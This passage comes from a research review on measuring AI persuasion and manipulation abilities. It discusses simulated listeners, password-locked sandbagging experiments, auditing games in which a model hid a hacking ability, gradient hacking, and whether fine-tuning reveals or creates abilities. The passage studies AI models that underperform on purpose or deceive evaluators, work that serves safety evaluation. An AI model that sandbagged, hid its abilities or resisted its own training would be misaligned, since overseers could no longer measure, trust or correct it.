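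The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When α and β both equal 1, the juror follows Bayes' rule, the standard for rational reasoning. Suppose a juror starts with a 10% probability of guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence with a strength of 9. A rational juror ends at 50%. One who underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, ends at 25%, and one who neglects the starting odds, with α = 0.5, ends at 75%.

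Large models could follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones could not reliably. Training small models to follow them reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5% on settings outside the training range. That error is the distance from the formula, so reducing it doesn't show that the listeners became more like people. A better test used real verdicts from the Old Bailey. The researchers estimated α and β for the judge in each of 446 court sessions, and stronger models given these values matched the verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better than models told only what kind of person to play.

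Small models also became more persuasive when they practised on listeners with varied reasoning styles. They changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on rational listeners, even when they were tested on GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini is another language model, so this again shows only transfer between simulators.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that tracks a person's beliefs in a network of probabilities. Its conversations scored 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for an ordinary language model. But a language model assigned these scores, and a simulator that sounds human may not be persuaded by the same arguments as people.

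### Testing the trained model on people

Researchers could test whether a gain transfers to real people by randomly assigning participants to talk with either the original model or the trained copy about the same harmless issues. The difference between the two models' persuasive effects would be the gain from training, which the researchers could compare with the gain on simulated listeners. They would also need to count manipulative cues in both sets of conversations.

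This test would need fewer people than training on people would. Going by the AISI study, about 1,650 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain of two points. If the researchers also tested both models on several simulators, they would learn which simulator best predicted the human result and could use it for topics too dangerous to test on people.

No study appears to have made this check for a model trained to persuade simulated users. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the simulated listener's changes of opinion looked reasonable. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, and in the Old Bailey games the juror was always a program.

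Williams and Carroll cite separate 2024 work by Wen and colleagues in support of their results. That work included a user study and found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers to factual and coding questions. This is evidence that training for approval can produce models that deceive people, but the work did not test whether tactics learned from a simulated listener would change a real person's opinion.

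## Testing whether fine-tuning finds an ability known to be hidden

A model that scores poorly even after being trained to persuade may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out. Researchers can learn how often training fails by trying it on models in which they have hidden an ability, because they know the ability is there. They have done this for programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but apparently not yet for persuasion.

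### Why training should bring out a hidden ability

In 2023 Hubinger gave a reason to expect fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities, based on the difference between how a model behaves and what it can do. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model would deceive a customer to make a sale. If the model recognises the test, it can give whatever answer looks safest without penalty. Fine-tuning doesn't solve this problem, because training a model to deceive customers reveals little about what it would have done without that training.

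Fine-tuning is much better at showing whether the model *could* deceive the customer. When evaluators train the model on good examples, every deliberately poor answer counts as an error, and training changes the weights to reduce errors. A model can therefore fake good conduct more easily than it can hide an ability that evaluators are training it to show. This reasoning would fail if a model could deliberately resist its training. Hubinger thought that unlikely, at least for training on demonstrations, until models are well beyond human ability.

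Hubinger trusted reinforcement learning less than demonstrations, but evaluators need it for tasks where they can recognise good work but can't produce it. One suggestion was to train the model on weak demonstrations first, then use reinforcement learning to improve on them.

Redwood Research is more concerned about what it calls "boring failures". It argues that fine-tuning removes underperformance only if the model underperforms during training as well as on the test, the training signal penalises that underperformance, and training eliminates what it penalises. Any of these conditions can fail without the model acting strategically.

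An evaluator with few tasks may never train on the one where the model underperforms. Suppose the evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test half, the training half contains no underperformance to correct. Splitting the tasks at random is a reliable safeguard only when there are many of them.

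Weak demonstrations give a poor training signal. If a model could shift opinion by 12 points and evaluators trained it to imitate salespeople who manage 6, the training would count the model's best replies as errors, because the salespeople would not have written them. Reinforcement learning avoids this, but if human graders can't tell an excellent reply from a good one, the model may learn to exploit their mistakes. Evaluators can partly compensate by taking more time, since a person can spend a week writing or judging something that a model produces in five minutes.

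Even expert demonstrations may be the wrong ones to train on, because a model's best strategy may differ from a human's. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. Training the agents to work like the experts might have made them perform worse.

Good demonstrations are also expensive, so there may be too few of them. Redwood Research expects a small number to be enough in many cases, since "do not underperform" is a simple lesson, like "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples. But if a model underperforms only rarely, this adds little to the total error, so training may not remove it. The essay concludes that only experiments can determine how well elicitation works.

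### How a password-locked test works

Greenblatt and colleagues devised the standard experiment. They trained a model to do a task well only when a password was in the prompt, and then tried to recover the ability without using the password. The test has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a strong model until it is good at a task, such as programming.
2. Train a much weaker model to imitate the strong one, so that its answers are poor but are still real attempts.
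3. Train a fresh copy of the strong model to give the strong answers when the password is present and the weak answers when it is absent.
4. Measure the locked model's score with and without the password.
5. Fine-tune the locked model on new problems, leaving out the password.
6. Test it on further problems, again without the password.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the start and end of the prompt. Most prompts meant to get weak answers contained a decoy, such as a chess opening or a remark about fluffy rugs, so that the model would respond to the password rather than to any odd sentence.

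The score with the password proves that the ability is there, and it sets a ceiling for judging the training:

recovered share = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 56% after training, the training has recovered 36 of the 40 points that the lock hid, or 90%. The share recovered can exceed 100% if the training also improves the model in other ways.

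### What the first experiment found

Greenblatt and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 3,726 "critiques", in which the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code.

For programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration, repeated many times in training, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using 4. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each one taught the model so little. Each answer is a single letter, which a model can easily memorise, whereas a worked solution shows a whole way of answering.

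On the critiques, the locked model fell far short of the strong model however many demonstrations the researchers used. They had used reinforcement learning to make the strong model's critiques better than the reference answers, so a locked model that imitated those answers could not match it. When they trained the locked model on the strong model's own critiques instead, it recovered almost all of the lost performance. The shortfall therefore came from the quality of the demonstrations, not from the lock.

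The same thing happened when the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made frequent mistakes. The locked models scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3's weapons and hacking abilities, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

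Demonstrations from one area usually unlocked abilities in others. Training on one branch of mathematics restored ability in the rest, and training on code helped with mathematics in a model locked on both. This worked even when each area had its own password, although results varied more on the multiple-choice questions.

Reinforcement learning needed no demonstrations, but it depended heavily on the quality of the locked model's initial answers. In one version, in each of 50 rounds, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers. A model that gets 10% right produces about 64 correct answers per round, while one that gets 0.1% right produces none in about half of the rounds (0.999⁶⁴⁰ is 0.53). The method recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, but did worse in mathematics, where the initial answers were so bad that the model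 seldom produced a correct solution. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped, as Hubinger had suggested it might.

All these models had learned the task before the researchers locked them, and a lock added that late might be unusually easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, but they did unlock, and the amount of data was still small.

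The experiment may also overstate how well fine-tuning works for other reasons. In two of the four tasks, training the locked model on more of the *weak* answers slightly raised its score, which suggests that almost any further training weakened the lock a little. The strong models had also just been trained intensively in the hidden skill, so it was easy to bring out. An ability that nobody had deliberately strengthened could take many more examples. For that reason, the researchers consider their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging.

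### Larger models and more selective locks

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the test on a larger scale at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed, and another team had to identify those two. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, ten times the size of the models in the 2024 experiment.

The investigators trained each model on a single correct demonstration from the task they were testing. After this training, Cedar, a model that underperformed on many tasks, always scored higher than it had with the password. Training it on one task usually restored its performance on the others too.

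The model called Oak underperformed on only one task, a hacking exercise. The investigators ran out of time to train models on that exercise. They trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in its hacking, and confidently but wrongly concluded that it was harmless. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration of the exercise would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

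Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which is roughly how developers make a helpful-only model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not return, and scores on most tasks dropped. Earlier studies had more success with this approach, often because their training examples were closer to the tests. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a helpful-only model's scores reflect all of its abilities.

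*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) covers the widest range of models. The researchers locked eleven models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance on average. The paper's main method, which edits the model's internal activity while it runs without changing its weights, recovered 94% to 101%.

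Both methods failed on a small model whose lock the researchers had strengthened with another round of training. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance, even though the password still restored nearly all of it. Fine-tuning can therefore miss most of an ability that a model is known to have.

### A test in which prompting did better

Another test of locked models gave a very different result. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on base and instruction-following versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, and on hardened versions of both. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly. For fine-tuning, it gives the average and spread of five runs.

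| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Hardened, base | Hardened, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |

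On the ordinary locked models, simple prompting beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. If the questions had four options, as such tests usually do, guessing would score about 25%, so an average of 17.8% would mean that the model was still choosing wrong answers on purpose, with its lock largely intact. Niyigaba and colleagues don't give the scores with the password alongside these results, so readers can't calculate the recovered share.

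Bad luck can't explain the whole difference. If the spreads are standard deviations, the average of 17.8 has a standard error of about 2 points, while the prompt with five examples scored 51.4. But an evaluator looking for a model's best performance would keep the best run, not the average. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the best of five is typically about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For the base model, that would be about 53% with the small set of added weights, not far below prompting. For the instruct model, it would be only about 34%.

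The number of demonstrations probably matters more. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparison, on models that had only been told to underperform, and may have used four here too. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. With only four, the result also depends a lot on which demonstrations the model gets. When Niyigaba and colleagues increased the number from 4 to 16 for another model, Qwen3-32B, its average rose from 63.6% to 73.8% and the spread between runs fell from 19.3 points to 2.0.

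The demonstrations may also have come from the wrong test. Niyigaba and colleagues took them from MMLU and also used MMLU questions to choose the training settings. But they had borrowed the locked models from an earlier project, and Le and colleagues report that the models that project released were locked on a different test, about hazardous knowledge. If these are the same models, the training was off-task, as it was for Oak. The scores also suggest this, because those for prompting are all multiples of 1/370, whereas the study's other tests appear to have had 400 questions. The locked models were therefore probably tested on a separate set of questions.

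This can't be the full explanation, though, because the five solved examples in the prompt apparently came from MMLU too, and they worked well. The locks may have been weak against prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their multiple-choice model to ignore a correct example in its prompt, and nothing suggests that these models were trained this way. That weakness would explain why prompting did so well, but the poor results from fine-tuning would still need an explanation.

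Strong locks don't explain why fine-tuning failed either, because it brought the *hardened* base model to 58.4%, twice the average for the ordinary one. The most likely explanation seems to be that the demonstrations were too few and came from the wrong test. Repeating the experiment with a few hundred from the right test would check this. The ability could be reached, since Le and colleagues recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden performance in what appear to be the same two models by editing their internal activity.

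The best method also varied by model. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four other models to underperform on MMLU, fine-tuning beat both kinds of prompting on three of them, in one case by 74% to 28%. On the fourth, Qwen3-32B, a prompt with five examples did better than fine-tuning on four demonstrations. Evaluators should therefore try both methods, run the training several times and report the highest score they can reproduce. If a fine-tuned model scores lower than the original model does with a good prompt, the training has failed, and evaluators shouldn't use its score as an estimate of what the model can do.

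### Whether fine-tuning covers what prompts could extract

An evaluator can't test prompts that nobody has invented yet. But if fine-tuning reliably brought out at least as much of a model's ability as any prompt could, the fine-tuned model's performance would be a cautious upper estimate of what future prompts could achieve.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Earlier training had made these versions lose, or appear to lose, their knowledge of dangerous biology. The researchers tried to recover this knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of "tampering", which changes a model's weights or internal activity.

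In a typical case, the original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, and the version with suppressed knowledge answered 24%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised that to 38%, and the best tampering attack to 71%. The fine-tuning took little compute and data, with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The researchers then compared fine-tuning with a prompt attack that AISI had kept private, which is a fairer test because most of the team didn't know how the attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

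That is good support for using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate, but not a guarantee. All 65 versions came from one small model, and 64 of them were snapshots from eight training runs, one for each method of suppressing the knowledge, so they are far from 65 independent trials. The two kinds of fine-tuning also gave different results, and the success rate uses the better one each time. On the original model, with nothing suppressed, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%.

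The Mistral results are a clearer exception, since ordinary prompts extracted far more than fine-tuning did. Che and colleagues had at least trained their models on the right subject, using biology texts before asking biology questions. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning extracts more than prompting when the evaluator has suitable training data, but may not when the data are scarce or off-topic.

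The pattern may even be reversed for persuasion. Supervised fine-tuning added almost nothing to the Llama models' persuasive effect in the AISI experiments, while a prompt asking for evidence did clearly better than one that only asked the model to be persuasive.

### What carries over to manipulation

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with known correct answers. A demonstration of how to solve a mathematics problem is right or wrong, and fine-tuning a model on one correct demonstration can be enough to recover its hidden ability. Nobody can be as confident that a particular conversation is a good demonstration of persuasion.

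The closest parallels are therefore the cases in which fine-tuning didn't recover the full hidden ability: the critiques, where the reference answers were worse than that ability, and the models that learned from Llama 7B's mistakes. In both cases, adding more demonstrations of the same quality didn't fix this. A developer that trains a model on thousands of mediocre sales conversations could get a low score for the same reason, and the size of the dataset would make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

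Persuasion is easier to grade in one respect than tasks such as scientific research, where graders may not recognise work that is better than their own. Researchers can measure whether the listener's opinion changed without understanding how the model changed it, and reinforcement learning can use that measurement as a reward. But one person's change of opinion is very weak evidence of how good one conversation was, so this reward is much noisier than a check on whether a program runs.

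Manipulation is harder to grade than persuasion, because the grader also has to decide whether the influence bypassed the listener's reasoning. If graders reward only the tactics they recognise, such as guilt or false urgency, the model will learn those, even if subtler ones would work better.

The best persuasive strategies may not be human ones, either. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with champion debaters, much of the models' advantage disappeared once the models had to write at roughly human length and speed. Training a model to imitate those debaters could teach it to write short, slow replies and make it less persuasive. The evaluator would then underestimate the model's ability despite using some of the best human demonstrations available.

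Reinforcement learning can find strategies that no demonstrator would have shown. For example, a program that learned to play the arcade game Q*bert found a bug that let it collect huge numbers of points without mastering the skills of expert players. Whether such a discovery counts as ability depends on the purpose of the test. For someone worried about fraud, a strange message that reliably gets people to hand over money is as dangerous as an eloquent one. But a trick that works only on a simulated listener is no danger to people, and counting it would make the estimate too high.

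Ethical limits also make it harder to choose training tasks. Researchers can train and test models on harmless topics, but the manipulation they worry about involves elections, extremism and fraud. Cedar's results, and most of those from Greenblatt and colleagues, suggest that training on one topic would unlock others. Le and colleagues found that a direction in a model's internal activity, identified using school science questions, could also unlock hazardous biology. But Oak underperformed on only one task, and training on other tasks had no effect. A model that held back only in conversations about elections might look fully unlocked after training on food supplements.

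*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that hidden ability is a particular concern in tests of manipulation, because misleading an evaluator about one's abilities is itself a form of manipulation. A model that was very good at manipulation might also be good at hiding that ability. One check the paper describes is adding random noise to a model's weights to see whether its performance improves, which would suggest sandbagging. That check now looks weak for locked models, because noise recovered no more than 3% of the hidden performance in the eleven that Le and colleagues tested.

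No password-locked test of persuasion seems to have been published, but researchers could build one from existing parts. They could train a model to reply like a highly persuasive system when it sees a password, and like a much less persuasive one otherwise. They would then measure how well it persuades volunteers on harmless topics, with and without the password. A second team without the password would try to recover the hidden ability using demonstrations, a reward model or reinforcement learning. That team could also train on some topics and test on others, to see whether fine-tuning would miss an ability hidden on only a few topics.

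The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. In the AISI experiments, about 1,650 participants in each group were enough to measure the difference between two systems to within about one point either way. Suppose the password adds 5 points of persuasive effect, and fine-tuning appears to recover 4. The true figure could be from 3 to 5 points, or 60% to 100% of the hidden effect. Even if the researchers knew the 5 points exactly, halving the margin of error would take four times as many people, or about 6,600 in each group. Simulated listeners would be far cheaper, but the result would apply only to them.

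Even a large test of this kind could show only that fine-tuning recovers an ability up to a level researchers had already observed. Redwood Research points out that all such experiments have this limit. If a model had a better way of persuading people that nobody had yet seen it use, its score with the password would also underestimate its ability.

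## Telling a revealed ability from a newly taught one

Fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability a model already has, but it can also teach the model a new one. A developer could probably train any large model to do well on a virology test by giving it enough virology papers, and the high score would be poor evidence of what the model knew beforehand. The same problem applies to manipulation. If an evaluator trains a mediocre persuader on a million successful sales calls and it becomes an excellent one, it may have learned much of that skill from the calls.

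The usual reply is that the distinction doesn't matter when the people of concern can run the same training. A fraudster with stolen weights wants a model that gets victims to pay, and has no reason to leave out training that works. People already retrain published models, and Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts 7,000 whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. An evaluator estimating what such people could build should therefore include taught abilities, if those people could get the necessary data and computing power.

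The reply is weaker when the worry is that the model itself will manipulate its users, since nobody will train the released model on a million sales calls. Lukas Finnveden, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a similar point about AI takeover. A very expensive training run may give a model abilities that it could not have used in a takeover attempt without that training.

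The source of an ability also affects who can obtain it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. If the ability came mostly from the sales calls, their owner could train another public model on them, so withholding this model would achieve little.

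### What training can change

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to manipulate people, so that one that used to decline to pressure anyone starts doing so. It can also make an existing ability more reliable, so that a model that found a listener's real objection once in a thousand conversations finds it in most of them. Or it can teach the model something it could not do at all before, such as planning an argument over several messages.

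*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes elicitation from creation using a model's "accessible support", meaning everything the model can practically produce with limited attempts, search and training. Making those behaviours more common is elicitation, and adding to them is creation. The word "practically" matters because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly it could already produce nearly anything.

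They also show why elicitation is easy to mistake for creation. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards good replies but penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. For a choice between two replies, the ideal result of this training is

new odds = old odds × e^(A/β),

where A is the extra reward for the better reply and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Take a tactic that the original model uses in one reply out of 1,000. If A/β is 5, training raises its share to 13%. At 7 the share is 52%, and at 9 it is 89%. An evaluator who had read 50 replies beforehand would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the tactic, and would probably take it for a new skill.

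The training method alone does not show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught a new one. Li and Liu reject the view that imitation can only bring out old abilities while reinforcement learning discovers new ones. Demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a weaker one behaviour it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model mostly reshuffles behaviour the model already had. An evaluator who trains a small model on a frontier model's conversations may therefore be measuring the frontier model's ability as well as the small model's.

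The line between a revealed ability and a newly taught one is blurry because it depends on how many replies someone can sample. Somebody who can generate 1,000 replies and pick the best has access to a rare tactic that somebody who sends the first reply does not. Li and Liu accept that there is no single way to measure accessible support. The concept also doesn't separate unwillingness from poor access, because a model that nearly always refuses and a model that nearly always tries and fails both rarely produce good replies. A direct instruction to persuade, or a helpful-only version of the model, should help a lot in the first case and much less in the second.

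### A definition with a limit of 1,000 examples

Finnveden proposed defining a model as capable of a task if it would start doing the task after fine-tuning on a small dataset that demonstrates how, with "at most 1000 data points". The dataset need not exist, but it should be one that a team of people who know how to do the task could reasonably write without tailoring every example to this particular model.

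This definition is much stricter than a limit on cost. Finnveden would let evaluators spend perhaps 1% of the original training budget on getting a model to perform a task it is capable of, but he thinks a run of that size could well add abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the same 1% as its limit for what counts as a capability, so it would include some things that Finnveden's definition leaves out.

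The definition assumes that the model can't "gradient hack", which means deliberately interfering with its own training. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues from research on tamper resistance that current models would find this hard. According to Casper's description of that research, the defences that developers build into open-weight models fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. A model has less control over its weights than its developer does, so it would presumably do no better. For models that might be able to gradient hack, Finnveden instead asks whether the model would do the task if doing so served its own goals, though nobody can test this directly.

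The definition is hard to apply to manipulation. A model either solves an equation or doesn't, but persuasion comes in degrees, so an evaluator has to set a pass mark, such as shifting volunteers' views by 8 percentage points on new topics. The evaluator also has to decide whether a data point is a message or a whole conversation. At 250 words each, 1,000 examples come to 250,000 words, enough to hold a campaign's entire handbook of facts and rebuttals. A model that did well on that campaign's issues afterwards might simply have learned the handbook's contents from the training data.

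Failed fine-tuning is even harder to interpret than success on a small dataset, which can at least show that a model is capable of something. Hackenburg and colleagues used 9,270 conversations, nine times the limit, and supervised fine-tuning hardly made their Llama models more persuasive. That doesn't show that the models lacked the ability, because a better set of 1,000 conversations might have worked.

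Reinforcement learning uses no demonstrations, so the definition doesn't apply to it directly. An evaluator could get round this in the Old Bailey games by collecting up to 1,000 of the trained prosecutor's winning arguments, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on them, and testing that copy on other trials. If it did about as well as the trained prosecutor, the ability was probably close to the surface. (A purist could object that a model's own transcripts suit it unusually well, which comes close to the tailoring that Finnveden rules out.)

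### What harmless persuasion training changed

The experiment by Chang and colleagues is a good test of these distinctions because its training set, without the deceptive arguments, had 1,014 examples, almost exactly Finnveden's limit. The researchers presented each claim as if a user had written it and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with the argument, going through the set three times. They trained a second copy on a malicious persona, using prompts paired with stereotypically harmful answers written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

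The test used the 600 topics from Kowal and colleagues' evaluation but removed the instruction to persuade. The new prompt only stated the claim, said that a person would give their view of it, and asked for a response. The simulated user then expressed doubt about the claim, and a judge model assessed whether the first reply tried to persuade the user of it. The table gives the percentage of replies that did.

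| Kind of claim | Original model | After harmless persuasion training | After malicious persona training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91 | 93 | 6 |
| Harmless opinions | 59 | 72 | 29 |
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 | 70 |
| Controversial issues | 78 | 77 | 30 |
| Undermining human control | 25 | 33 | 59 |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0 | 4 | 82 |

The jump on conspiracy theories is far too big to be explained by which topics happened to be in the test, but the rise from 0% to 4% could be due to chance. That category had 100 topics with one conversation on each, so the rise amounts to four conversations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The rise from 25% to 33% could also be due to chance. Chang and colleagues ran no significance tests and trained each version only once.

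These are changes in willingness to persuade, because the judge counted attempts and nobody measured whether they worked. The original model could already argue a side, since it did so for most of the true and controversial claims. One harmful claim was about kidnapping someone's relative and sending the family videos of torture. The original model agreed with the user that this was wrong. The trained model made an unimpressive attempt to persuade the user, calling their view "deeply troubling" and suggesting that extreme measures may sometimes be necessary to protect others.

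The malicious persona is stronger evidence for the same point. A rise from 0% to 82% after a single pass through the data looks like a model dropping its objections to arguing for atrocities, since harmful answers on other subjects are unlikely to have taught it how to do so. The fall from 91% to 6% on harmless facts also fits this explanation, although the judge counted only persuasion *towards* a claim, so a model that argued against a true statement scored the same as one that stayed neutral.

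Part of the conspiracy result may also have a simpler explanation. In training, every claim was followed by an argument in its favour, so the model may have learned to argue for any statement it is given without gaining a new tendency to mislead people. This habit can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because it would also have produced many more attempts to argue for the plainly harmful acts. Safety training seems to have still restrained the model there.

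Chang and colleagues tried to produce the same change without altering the weights, by steering the model's internal activity toward a persona while it ran. This did not reliably increase attempts, even with a direction derived from examples of persuasion. But they did not report fine-tuning a model on unrelated material, such as 1,014 explanations of how to cook something. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the persuasion data and how much any further training would have caused.

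### How little training is enough

The most informative check is to plot performance against the number of training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues needed only a few demonstrations to bring out hidden programming ability, and later work has tried to quantify this kind of observation.

Donoway and colleagues define a quantity called excess description length, or EDL, which measures how much generally useful information a model takes from its training data. They record how badly the model predicts each example when it first meets it, before learning from it, and compare this with how badly the finished model predicts new examples:

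EDL = sum over all examples of (error at first sight − final error on new examples).

The error is measured in bits, and EDL is the sum of the gaps between a model's error on each example and its final level. In an invented example, one model is 0.8 bits worse than its final level on each of the first five examples and then reaches that level, so its EDL is 4 bits. Another model starts with the same gap but closes it steadily over 1,000 examples, so its gap averages 0.4 bits and its EDL is 400 bits. The two models may start and finish with the same scores, but the second had to learn a hundred times as much.

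*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and several other tasks. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model a comparable level of performance took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

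A related method limits how much of the model training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter takes 16 bits to store, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 letters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model rhetoric, so any ability such a small change unlocks was very likely already in the model.

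EDL would be hard to use on persuasion. Most of the information in a persuasive message is in its wording, so a model could get much better at predicting such messages by learning their style. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of a reply that contains the answer, but a sales pitch has no such part. Evaluators would probably have to plot the persuasive effect itself when testing for manipulation.

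The shape of a learning curve can mislead. Donoway and colleagues warn that an early jump may only mean that the model has learned the expected format. A slow start may mean that the task has many parts. If a model learning to persuade must see at least one example of each of 50 kinds of objection, and the examples arrive at random, it will need about 225 examples on average to cover every kind. Performance may then climb faster as the model learns the last few kinds, which is a sign that training is teaching the ability rather than revealing it. These models of learning are deliberately simple, and a real curve is likely to mix several of them.

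### Controls for the training data

The easiest control is to give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on unrelated material. Any further training may weaken a model's safety habits a little, and subtracting the second copy's gain from the first's removes that effect. A more closely matched control would keep the same claims but replace each one-sided argument with a balanced discussion. If a copy trained on the balanced discussions improved as much, the improvement would have come from learning about the topics rather than from learning to persuade.

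Another control is to test on topics and listeners that were not in the training data. In the best case that *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* describes, evaluators split one dataset at random and test on the part they held back. This helps catch a model that has memorised its training examples, but holding back whole subjects is safer. A random split of political conversations may put a carbon target for 2050 in one part and the same target for 2045 in the other. The model could then reuse its rebuttals, and the estimate would be too high for every other issue.

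An average over many subjects can hide a large gain on one of them. Suppose training on election conversations adds 8 points of persuasive effect, but only on elections, and elections make up 5% of the test. The average gain is then 0.4 points. Evaluators should report the gain for each subject, especially since a narrow gain has two possible causes. The training may have taught the model facts about elections, or the model may have been holding back on that one task, as with Oak.

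Evaluators can also give a weaker model the same training as the stronger one. If the weaker model catches up, the data probably supplied the ability, or the task was easy for both. For example, when GPT-4o chose the replies of a small Llama model, the resulting persuasiveness did not come entirely from Llama. If the weaker model gains nothing, the stronger one probably already had something the weaker one lacked, which could be persuasive ability or a general ability to learn from examples. An earlier snapshot of the same model would make a better comparison than a much smaller model because it would be the same size.

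### Success and attempts

A model that tries more often will change more minds even if it is no better at it. Assuming that it has no effect when it doesn't try,

average effect = share of conversations with an attempt × effect per attempt.

If each attempt moved a listener by 5 points (an invented figure), then with Chang and colleagues' attempt rates on conspiracy theories, the average effect would more than double, from 1.15 points to 2.95, with no increase in skill.

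Dividing each model's average effect by its attempt rate gives only a rough comparison, because the original model may attempt only the topics that are easiest for it, while the trained copy may attempt them all. A better method is to assign topics at random, instruct both models to argue for every one, and check that they did. On topics where the original still refuses, a helpful-only version can replace it.

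### An example with invented learning curves

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator fine-tunes a model on persuasive conversations and measures how well it persuades volunteers on topics that were not in the training. The evaluator also gives a copy of the model the same amount of unrelated training, and fine-tunes a weaker, already public model on the persuasive conversations.

| Training conversations | Tested model | Tested model, unrelated data | Weaker model |
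|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The tested model gains 5 points from the first 100 conversations. Unrelated training accounts for 1 of those points, and the weaker model gains only half a point from the same data. So these conversations taught very little, and the tested model must already have had most of what it needed.

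The attempt rates show whether training mainly revealed an ability or taught a new one. If the original model tried to persuade in 40% of conversations and the copy trained on 100 examples tried in all of them, the effect per attempt was 7.5 points (3.0/0.4) before training and 8.0 afterwards. Almost all of the gain would then have come from greater willingness to persuade, which the learning curve alone would not have shown.

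As the training set grows from 1,000 to 10,000 conversations, the tested model gains another 2.5 points and the weaker one gains 3.5. The added data are probably teaching both models. By Finnveden's definition, the tested model is capable of an effect of 8.5 points, so 11 would overstate its hidden ability. But 11 is the right estimate of the effect that a consultancy with 10,000 suitable conversations could achieve with the model.

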